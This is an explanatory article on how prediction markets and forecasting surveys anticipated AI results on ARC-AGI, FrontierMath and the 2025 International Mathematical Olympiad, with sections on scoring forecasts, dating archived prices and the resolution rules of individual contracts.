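# Crowd forecasts of ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and Mathematical Olympiad results, 2024 to 2025

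## The forecasting venues, the three tests and the earlier misses

Crowd forecasting means asking many people how likely an event is, or when it will happen, and combining their answers into one number. Some websites let people bet against each other, while others collect stated probabilities and publish the median. Both kinds of site have carried questions about artificial intelligence for years, and results between December 2024 and July 2025 settled several of them.

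On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. It scored high on two tests where earlier models had done poorly, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world contest for secondary-school students. People had made numerical forecasts of all these results beforehand. Forecasters had badly underpredicted AI progress in 2021 and 2022, giving scores and probabilities that were too low, which raises the question of whether they did so again.

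### How each venue produces a number

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 40 cents, the price implies a probability of 40%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 55% expects to make 15 cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* says, "To bet on a prediction market is to correct a mispricing." This works only if enough people know better and find it worth their while to trade. Someone who is certain of an event a year away gains only three cents by buying at 97 cents, and might earn more from a savings account, so prices near 0% or 100% are less reliable to the exact percentage point than prices in the middle.

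Kalshi and Polymarket run real-money markets. Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade in dollars. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, and its traders pay with a digital token pegged to the dollar. Both match opposing orders. If one person offers 40 cents for "yes" and another offers 60 cents for "no", whoever is right receives the combined dollar.

Manifold's main site is a play-money market. Its users bet mana, which they can't convert to cash, according to Manifold Markets' *Manifold FAQ*, and the site gives every newcomer some for free. Manifold defends play money by arguing that its traders compete for prestige, and that sports betting and the internal markets of firms such as Google have shown that such markets can forecast. Traders don't need to wait for someone to take the other side of a bet, because an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, sells them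 shares from a pool. Manifold Markets' technical note *Maniswap* describes this program as a modified version of Uniswap, a system for exchanging cryptocurrencies.

A big price jump on a small Manifold market may come from a single trader, because the same bet moves the price more in a smaller pool. In the simplest form of the Uniswap design, the program keeps the product of its YES shares and its NO shares constant, and the price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total. Suppose the pool holds 100 of each, for a price of 50%, and a trader spends 50 mana on YES. The program turns the mana into 50 YES and 50 NO shares, adds them to the pool, and then gives the trader YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. The pool now holds 150 NO and about 67 YES, the trader has about 83 YES, and the price is 69%. In a pool ten times the size, the same bet would have moved the price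 only to 52%.

Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading. For a question about a date or a score, they enter a curve of probabilities over the possible answers. The site publishes the median, with more weight on recent forecasts, as the community prediction. Metaculus stresses in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it does not run a prediction market, and contrasts itself with Kalshi. Users earn scores that reward them for reporting what they believe.

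If one forecaster among a hundred moves from 10% to 90%, the median community prediction barely changes, however good that forecaster's reasons are. The median can also be slow to reflect news, because it moves only as individual users update their forecasts, while on a market a single well-funded trader can move the price within minutes.

Like Metaculus users, forecasters on Good Judgment Open stake their reputations, not money. The site grew out of the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that established the term "superforecaster". Users enter probabilities and can update them at any time. The site combines recent entries into a crowd forecast and scores each user once the outcome is known.

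AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to general readers, ran a one-off survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asking people to forecast several markers of AI progress for 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports 421 respondents after filtering, each of whom could skip any question. The o3 announcement happened to fall in the middle of the survey, so the answers split into a group from before the news and a group from after it. The two groups are made up of different people, so comparing them does not show whether individuals changed their minds. Because respondents chose to take part in a survey about AI, they are a poor sample of the public, but perhaps a decent one of people who follow AI closely.

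### ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and the olympiad

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to slide each block until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the format in 2019 to test whether a system can solve an unfamiliar problem rather than recall a similar one from training.

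Language models did terribly on ARC-AGI for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while crude programs that tried huge numbers of candidate rules had reached up to 50% long before. Anyone extrapolating from language models alone would have seen scores barely rise in four years.

The 85% figure comes from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, which promised to keep its Grand Prize contest running until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that reached that score. This gave forecasters a ready-made threshold for "solved", though there is no theory behind it of what changes between 84% and 86%.

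Scores also depend on which puzzles a system faces and how much computing it may use. ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles. It scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's limit of $10,000 in computing costs, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. On the 400 puzzles that anyone can download, it scored 82.8% and 91.5% respectively. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training set. o3 therefore passed 85% in its expensive configuration, but it did not come near meeting the terms of the Grand Prize. A large combination of cheap entries to the competition could reach 81% on a third, fully private set, which got far less attention. ARC Prize concluded in the same post that the original test was "now saturating". It was already preparing a harder successor and developing a third generation.

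FrontierMath came out in November 2024, weeks before o3. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, commissioned mathematicians to write unpublished problems, so that the solutions could not be in any model's training data. The problems range from roughly the difficulty of a hard student competition to ones that would take a specialist days. Each has a definite answer, usually a number or other exact object, that a computer can check.

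At launch, the best models solved no more than about 2% of FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the best score at 2.0% before o3, 24% after it, and 40.7% when the AI Digest survey's questions for 2025 resolved. When nearly every model scores close to zero, forecasters can learn almost nothing from the scores about how well the next one will do.

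The olympiad tests the ability to write proofs. Contestants face three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Human graders mark each solution from 0 to 7, for a maximum of 42 points, and give little partial credit. Epoch AI explained shortly before the 2025 contest that a contestant who finds the right answer but fails to prove it gets at most one point. A model can therefore do well on FrontierMath, where only the answer counts, and still fail at the olympiad. The training that had made language models good at mathematics relied heavily on problems with short answers, and the models were worse at writing proofs. o3's FrontierMath score in December 2024 therefore gave forecasters some evidence about the July 2025 olympiad, but less than they might expect given that both test mathematics.

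The score needed for a gold medal is not fixed. The organisers rank the contestants and give gold to about the top 8%, silver to the next 16% or so and bronze to the next 24%. In three of the ten years before the 2025 contest, four complete solutions were enough for gold; in the other seven it took five. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. The cut-off depends on how hard the problems are for teenagers, which can differ from how hard they are for machines. For instance, a program can solve some geometry problems through long coordinate calculations, but Google DeepMind's AlphaProof failed in 2024 on the combinatorics problems, which depend more on invention than on background knowledge. Forecasting whether AI would win gold in 2025 therefore partly meant forecasting which six problems the organisers would choose.

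### The misses of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had his research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a site where forecasters win money for accuracy. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The four included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Steinhardt's group had created MATH, and at least one person had told them the benchmark was pointless because models were so far from being able to solve the problems.

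When the crowd made its forecasts, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. It predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, almost exactly what it had expected for 2025. Steinhardt had initially found that 2025 forecast startlingly bold. On MMLU the crowd predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given 90% probability. The crowd underestimated language models, but its forecasts for the two vision tests were much closer. Progress on recognising actions in videos was slightly faster than predicted (75.3% against 73.0%), while the result on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering was below the forecast (66.6% against 70.4%).

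The forecasters' errors might be partly explained by the small prizes, about $20 per participant per question, and by Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a range people could enter. Steinhardt answered both objections with a separate forecast of MATH performance in 2026, for which he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record whose tool had no such limits. The score achieved in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

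Google announced the MATH record, set by its language model Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day of the contest's deadline. The previous best score was about 7%, so if Google had waited until 1 July, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been judged too optimistic. The forecast was still poor, since nobody had predicted a jump anywhere near 43 points, but when progress comes in jumps, one day can change whether a forecast is judged too high or too low.

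*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' predictions for the next round, which covered June 2023. The best MATH score by then was 69.6%, somewhat below the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above the middle of his forecast for that test. The Metaculus community prediction was slightly more accurate than his. Hypermind's crowd missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. This error looks avoidable, because the crowd's median was 72.5% and Steinhardt estimated that simply combining two existing methods would have given 74.2%. A forecaster who had taken part on Hypermind suspected that the site's display of current scores pulled uninformed users' forecasts down.

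The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in the same months, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. Others were superforecasters, defined in the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* as experienced forecasters with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. Over four stages, participants first gave forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not move either side much.

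Most of the 172 questions concern the distant future, but 38 had answers by mid-2025. Four of those were about AI benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages) and the year an AI would first win olympiad gold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
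|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single surprise at 2.3% proves little, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck, but they aren't independent, because one general improvement in language models could have raised all four results. Participants could not revise their olympiad forecasts after 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared and two years and nine months before the 2025 results. The olympiad figure records what careful people believed in 2022, so it would be unfair to compare it with a market price from the night before the results.

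The superforecasters were too optimistic about new technology on two climate questions in the same tournament, which suggests that they were not habitually cautious about it. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The domain experts were further off on both. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, despite the wide gap between them on the AI questions in the table. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that simply extended the existing trend.

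The same pattern has appeared since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

The main contrary evidence comes from Metaculus. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from the site in 2019, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no sign of bias when he pooled the questions. Metaculus also did well in Steinhardt's comparison, so it is risky to assume that all forecasters share the same failing. The worst misses came from Hypermind's crowd and the superforecasters of 2022, and neither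 group set the prices on Manifold, Kalshi or Polymarket two years later.

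## How to judge whether a crowd underpredicted

A crowd that put 30% on an event that then happened may have underestimated AI, or its forecast may have been right, since events with a true chance of 30% happen three times in ten. To tell which, a reader needs a forecast with a reliable date, a suitable way of scoring it, and usually more than one result.

### Fixing the eve price

The forecast to judge is the eve price, the last price or community prediction before the result became public. In an invented example, a contract on whether an AI will pass some test by 31 December trades at 12% on 19 November and 45% on 19 December, and the next day a company announces that its model has passed. The eve price of 45% means the crowd thought the event was close to a coin flip, which is hardly a failure. A critic who used the price from a month earlier, about one chance in eight, could fairly call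 the forecast a bad miss.

Both descriptions are accurate. The November price shows how well the crowd anticipated the result a month ahead, and the eve price shows how much the result surprised it on the day. Comparing one site's November price with another site's December price therefore doesn't show that the December crowd was wiser.

A later price can also make a crowd look worse. Suppose an event could happen at any time during a year, and its contract trades at 30% on 1 January. If the event hasn't happened by 1 December, only a month remains, so the price should have fallen to about 3% even if nobody has changed their mind about how fast AI is moving. If the event then happens in mid-December, the eve price makes the crowd look far more mistaken than the January price does. For events without a scheduled date, an earlier price is therefore also worth reporting. Traders with inside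 knowledge may also have pushed up the eve price while the public knew nothing.

Forecasts of routine scheduled events barely improve in the last day. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) studied Kalshi contracts on 1,421 basketball games. Prices from a day before the game had an average Brier score (the squared error of a probability, so lower is better) of 0.204, compared with 0.199 for the last price before it started. The choice of forecast date matters much more in AI, where a month can bring a new model or a leaked result.

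Metaculus's scores can't replace this step, because they average forecasts over the whole life of a question. According to Metaculus's *Scores FAQ*, a forecast that stood for an hour counts a twenty-fourth as much as one that stood for a day. A crowd that forecast 5% for eleven months and 90% just before the event would score poorly, even though its last forecast was excellent. The site also has "spot" scores, which count only the forecast at one moment, but that is normally the moment when the site first reveals the community prediction.

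### Scoring a probability

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, it measures surprise in bits, where each extra bit means half the probability. An event forecast at 50% carries one bit of surprise, an event at 25% carries two, and an event at 30% carries 1.74. Metaculus uses natural logarithms and rescales them, so a 30% forecast gets about −74 on its Baseline score if the event happens, while a 50% forecast gets zero.

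| Price of an event that happened | Brier score | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 45% | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.74 |
| 12% | 0.77 | 3.06 |
| 3% | 0.94 | 5.06 |
| 0.3% | 0.99 | 8.38 |

The Brier and log scores differ most on long shots. If an unlikely event happens, forecasts of 0.3% and 3% get nearly the same Brier score, but their log scores differ by more than three bits. The log score is therefore the better guide when a crowd had almost ruled something out.

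Even a perfect forecaster sometimes gets bad scores. If an event has a true chance of 30%, a forecaster who says 30% will score 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, for an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For an event with a true chance of 5%, the same calculation gives 0.0475. Brier scores are therefore not comparable across questions with different base rates, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. If Manifold scores 0.10 on one set of AI questions and Metaculus scores 0.20 on another, Metaculus may just have asked harder questions. A fair comparison needs forecasts on the same question from the same day.

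Subtracting the average price from the share of events that happened shows the direction of the error, which neither score does. If twenty AI contracts had an average price of 30% and ten of the events happened, the crowd was 20 points too low.

Prices also don't exactly measure what traders believe. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that on Kalshi and Polymarket, how closely prices match outcomes varies with the topic, the time left and the size of trades. Political prices in particular are too close to 50%. It would be rash to correct AI contract prices in the same way, but a gap of a few points between price and outcome rate is only weak evidence that the crowd underpredicted.

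### Finding the percentile of a date or a score

A crowd's forecast of a date can be judged by how much probability it had placed on dates up to the actual one. Suppose a crowd gives an invented milestone a 10% chance of coming by the end of 2025, 25% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. If the milestone comes on the last day of 2025, it is two years earlier than the median and falls at the 10th percentile. If the crowd's probabilities were right, a result that early would happen one time in ten.

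Metaculus marks the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile on its charts, and its cumulative view gives the percentile of any other date. If only the quartiles are still available, a reader can tell that the milestone fell in the earliest quarter of the forecast, but not whether it fell at the 24th percentile or the 2nd.

A forecast of a score works the same way, except that an underpredicted result falls near the top of the distribution. Suppose a crowd spreads its probability evenly over scores from 0% to 60%, with a median of 30%, and a model scores 50%. Five sixths of the crowd's probability was below that score, so the result is at the 83rd percentile, which is high but unremarkable. A more confident crowd with the same median might have spread its probability evenly from 20% to 40%. Its median would also have been 20 points too low, but it would have given a score of 50%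 no chance.

The continuous ranked probability score can measure that difference. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) describes it as essentially an extension of the Brier score. For every possible result, it squares the gap between the crowd's cumulative probability and the correct value, which is 0 below the actual result and 1 from there on, then adds up the squares. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. The wide forecast scores 11.7 points and the narrow one 16.7, while a crowd certain of 30% would score the full 20.

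If a crowd is well calibrated, the outcomes of many questions should be spread evenly across the percentiles of its forecasts, from 0 to 100. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) defines calibration this way for forecasts of this kind. If a crowd underpredicts AI progress, outcomes will cluster at low percentiles on date questions and at high percentiles on score questions.

### What a few surprises can prove

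When a single event priced at 30% happens, the price may have been right, or the true chance may have been 60% and the crowd far too low. The event was twice as likely under the second explanation, so it should double the odds of that explanation relative to the first. This is some evidence of bias, but someone who began by thinking bias unlikely should still think so afterwards.

If three such events are independent, the chance that all three happen is 2.7% if the crowd's prices were right (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) and 21.6% if the true chances were 60%. Seeing all three happen is then eight-to-one evidence of bias. But if the events either all happen or all fail to happen, those chances are 30% and 60%, so the evidence is only two to one, the same as for a single event.

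AI results are usually partly correlated. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that some lab finds a much better training method. With the method, each of three milestones has a 90% chance; without it, each has a 10% chance. The correct forecast for each milestone is then 30%, yet all three happen 18% of the time, nearly seven times as often as if they were independent. A single model, o3, produced the jumps on both ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, so counting them as two separate failures of the crowd would overstate the evidence that it underpredicted.

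*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that questions be as uncorrelated as possible, partly to limit how much forecasters benefit from luck. Metaculus can give strongly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can base every forecast on one guess about an underlying cause, such as who wins an election, and score very well on dozens of questions if the guess is right. A forecaster who assumed that AI would improve sharply in 2025 could have built an excellent record in the same way.

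The choice of questions can also create a false impression of bias. Suppose ten date questions all have a median of 2030, and two of the events happen in 2025. A reviewer who scores only those two will conclude that the crowd's forecasts were five years too late, even though the other eight events may happen after 2030. Hoga and Lehmann call this a "surprisingly early bias" and left out every question whose answer might not have been available when they collected their data. AI milestones need the same care because people revisit the forecasts for o3, which was a surprise, but few revisit a contract on something AI was supposed to do by December and didn't.

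A study of 202 Metaculus forecasters suggests that they usually overestimate the chance of unscheduled events. Events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time when they had a scheduled date, but only 17.1% when they could happen at any moment before a deadline. The study attributes the gap to impatience, because forecasters get their points soon after an event occurs and so lean towards predicting that it will happen early. In the study's model, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and who values an early reward 1.5 times as much as a late one, does best by reporting 36%.

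The gap remained in comparisons of each forecaster's own forecasts that adjusted for differences in topic. Only 3% of the forecasts on unscheduled events were about AI, so AI may still be an exception. But Metaculus crowds usually forecast too high on unscheduled events, so a run of forecasts that were too low on unscheduled AI milestones is somewhat stronger evidence that they underpredict AI progress.

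### Measuring how fast a price moved

A price can be badly wrong on the eve and still react well to the news. To measure the reaction, take the share of the gap between the eve price and the final value that the price has closed after a given time:

share closed = (price after that time − eve price) ÷ (final value − eve price)

If a hypothetical contract moves from 26% to 80% within an hour and eventually pays out at 100%, it closed 73% of the gap in that hour (54 of 74 points). Timing should start when the result became public, which may be hours before most newspapers covered it.

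The share can mislead when the gap is small. A contract that goes from 96% to 98% has closed half its gap to 100% by moving two points, so the raw prices belong beside the percentage. The final value is 100% or 0% for a contract that the news settles. For a contract that stays open, such as one on a milestone two years away, one can use a later price. If that contract jumps from 20% to 50% on the news and falls to 40% a month later, using 40% as the final value puts the share closed after the jump at 150%. A share above 100% suggests an overreaction, unless other news brought the price back down.

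Kalshi's basketball contracts show roughly how fast a market can react under good conditions. Angelini and De Angelis calculated each team's chance of winning from the score, the clock and other facts about the game, and compared it with the price minute by minute. When the calculated chance moved by 10 points, the price moved by about 6.4 points in the same minute. When the price fell 10 points short, it made up about 4.6 points over the next five minutes, beyond what new events in the game explained. Prices fell further short when there was little trading, but traders could not have profited from the delay because the difference between buying and selling prices would have wiped out the gain.

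AI announcements don't come with an official result, so traders have to work out whether a company's claim is real and whether it meets the resolution criteria, the written rules that settle the contract. A price that stops at 80% for a day may reflect reasonable doubt about those rules, even if everyone has read the news. On Metaculus, a forecast that closes only a small share of the gap may only reflect how slowly a median moves.

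### Small crowds, old forecasts and misdated pages

With only a few forecasters, a median can move even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. When the one at 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops from 60% to 50%. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), a question about ARC-AGI, had four forecasters, so its quartiles are weak evidence of what a wider crowd believed.

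Forecasts can also be out of date. A Metaculus forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it, and giving recent forecasts extra weight doesn't help if the newest one is six months old. In a thinly traded market, the displayed price may come from a trade made before the news. Polymarket normally shows the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, so a bid of 34 cents and an asking price of 40 cents appear as 37%. If the two are more than 10 cents apart, it shows the last traded price instead, however old that is. A price is therefore more informative when recorded with the recent trading volume and the gap between bid and ask.

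Many old forecasts survive only on archived copies of web pages, which are dated by when someone saved them. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) opened on 4 December 2024, sixteen days before OpenAI announced o3. A copy saved on 22 February 2025 gives a median from 15 forecasters but doesn't date their forecasts. Some or all of them may have known about o3, so the median can't be used as a forecast from the eve of the announcement. The copy of the ARC-AGI question, saved on 21 February 2025, is less of a problem. That question resolved as of 20 December, which ended the forecasting, so the copy should show roughly where the crowd stood then. A forecaster may still have updated between the announcement and a moderator closing the question.

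The saved date may not apply to everything on the page. Web archives label a copy with the time they saved the main page, but they often save its images and data at other times. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) found that at most 17.9% of copies were both complete and consistent in time. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) describes a weather page from December 2004 with a logo from 8.1 years later.

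Pages that load their data separately are especially risky, since the archive can pair a page from one day with data from another. Weigle (2023), in *Right HTML, Wrong JSON*, reports almost 15,000 copies of CNN's front page, from April 2015 to July 2016, in which the page and its data were more than two days apart. A forecasting site that loads its prices this way could show a January price on a page saved in December. Old articles can also mix dates, because an embedded chart or sidebar may keep updating long after publication.

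The best remedy is the trade history, where it survives. Manifold's data give the time of each bet and the price before and after it, so one can look up the last bet before the announcement.

Failing that, the number of traders helps to date a price, because a count of everyone who has ever traded on a market normally only goes up. Suppose an undated screenshot shows a price of 41% and 212 traders. A blog post from 3 December mentions the same market with 198 traders, and a reliable copy from 12 December shows 230. The screenshot must come from between those dates, so its price predates an announcement on 20 December. If the later copy were from 28 December instead, the count alone would not show whether the screenshot came before or after the announcement.

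Comments can narrow the range of possible dates. A page can't be older than its newest comment, and a label such as "3 days ago" is relative to when the page loaded, so one comment with a known date is enough to date the page. Traders also tend to quote the price when they argue about it. If someone wrote on 10 December that 41% seemed too high, that comment dates the price better than the archive's label does. A lack of comments about the announcement suggests that the page came first, but on a market with few traders it may only mean that nobody had looked.

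## What each contract required and how it was settled

In 2025 Manifold and Polymarket both ran markets on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of the year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores that July. Manifold's market resolved Yes, but on Polymarket Yes last traded at a tenth of a cent. Polymarket's rules tied the outcome to two prizes, and neither company had won either.

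Anyone who scores those prices as forecasts of the same event will score at least one of them incorrectly. The resolution criteria matter as much as the date of the price, and the contracts' titles often described those criteria poorly.

### The bet behind Manifold's long-running market

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for a prediction on which they differed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

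Christiano and Yudkowsky bet reputation rather than money. Yudkowsky's probability that an AI would win gold was 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit on the log score. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano also said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

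He first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking up old problems and medal cut-offs, and later attributed his initial doubt to a habit of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He thought gold would most likely go to a traditional theorem-proving program, in a year when four solutions were enough. He thought a language model was very unlikely to be able to solve hard combinatorics problems.

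Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, turned the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky into a market. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so Chen would not have to judge the mathematics. But the two men had described different events. Christiano meant an AI built before the olympiad it took. Yudkowsky had written that he stood by his number for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which could include a system finished that autumn, after the olympiad. Chen added "the end of" to the title in July 2024. He told traders that he would let the two confer if they disagreed, but that one confirmation would be enough.

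Traders argued about this for months. After OpenAI announced o3, one of them proposed testing its smaller version, o3-mini, on the 2024 problems and settling the market at once if it scored gold. Another objected that o3-mini didn't exist before the 2024 contest. Christiano replied in Manifold's comment section that he would now judge only on the 2025 olympiad.

Christiano set out his full terms in a later comment, before the 2025 results. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. It could draft many proofs but had to choose one to submit, and it would get no partial credit. Like the contestants, it had four and a half hours each day to solve three problems. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and wouldn't quibble over whether a solution deserved six points or seven.

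Some of the terms covered unlikely situations. If a company reported how long its system took on the problems it solved but not on the others, Christiano would assume that the system had split the remaining time evenly among the others. For example, if it solved the first problem of a day almost instantly, it would have two and a quarter hours for each of the other two, so a solution to either would count if it took two hours but not if it took three.

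He was stricter about selection. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each and report only the one that won, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. He would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest, but would be more suspicious of later attempts.

Christiano also estimated how much the wording mattered. He would have given 10% instead of 8% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until the end of the year, and a much higher probability if it could attempt any past olympiad at any time.

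The July results fitted his narrower version. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the company's model worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Both companies' systems scored 35 points out of 42 by solving five problems completely, so the result didn't depend on partial credit. The olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that the Manifold market had resolved Yes "with Paul confirming". Because the results came in July, nobody had to decide whether a system finished in the autumn would have counted.

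Both systems were language models, the kind Christiano had thought least likely to manage it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that both solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and missed the sixth, which was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano lost on the medal, but the 2025 results didn't count against his prediction about the hardest problem.

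Manifold also ran a sweepstakes version of this market, as it then did for selected markets, in which traders could withdraw their winnings as dollars. It annulled that version on 9 December 2024, seven months before the gold scores. A trader who asked why was told that the criteria were "not really good enough for a sweepstakes market" and that someone had converted the market in haste. The play-money version continued with the same criteria.

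### A fixed contest, and models the public could use

Christiano and Yudkowsky had no role in deciding the outcome of a separate Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*. It covered only the 2025 problems and required reliable publications to report the gold by 20 August. The AI had to work within the human time limits, without internet access and without prior access to the problems. A system of several models could qualify.

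This market was stricter about dates than the long-running one, but looser about when the lab finished its system. Traders complained that a company could try many versions of a program such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof until one happened to win. The market's author replied that companies rarely publish their models, so outsiders usually can't check when one was finished. A one-month deadline at least left less time for cheating. The author also wanted rules under which the silver-medal result of 2024 would have counted as a silver if AlphaProof had kept to the time limits instead of taking up to three days.

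The July scores met these terms a month before the deadline, but they didn't help anyone who had bet on a publicly available model. OpenAI described the winner as an experimental research model and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on 29 July for this reason. It counted a model as publicly accessible if the public knew about it and some people outside the lab had been able to run it, so external safety testing of an unreleased model would have been enough. An internal tool like AlphaProof didn't qualify. The market's creator wanted to keep information about the problems from reaching the AI, and a model that is already public can't have trained on problems that nobody has written yet.

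One trader contested the settlement, citing a new paper that reported a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model released before the contest. The researchers had added scaffolding, software that prompts a model repeatedly and has it check its own drafts. The market's creator answered that the researchers had also given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. People who know the solutions can steer a model towards them, and could even paste the answers into the prompt. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, had found no public model close to gold. The creator offered Yes bettors twice what they would have won, to be paid if the same prompting method worked with the same models on the 2026 problems.

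Traders also argued about the same paper on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. In this market, a model could qualify even if nobody outside the lab could run it, as long as a public paper had described it in detail before the contest. A trader noted that the researchers had given small hints on two problems and didn't mention time limits. Even without the hints, the model's eligibility would have been unclear, because the scaffolding was newer than the contest and the rules didn't cover an old model inside new software. The market stood at 5% during the argument.

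Manifold's *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?* had a later deadline, which changed the answer. A lab could release its model after the contest, provided it hadn't trained on the problems. The market also allowed nine hours for all six problems together, which is slightly easier than two separate sessions because time saved on one day's problems could go to the other's. In late November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model that anyone could download. *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (Willison, 2025) quotes the accompanying paper, which reports a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad. The market's creator said the model "very likely" counted, unless DeepSeek had trained it on synthetic questions based on the 2025 problems. By then the price was 91%.

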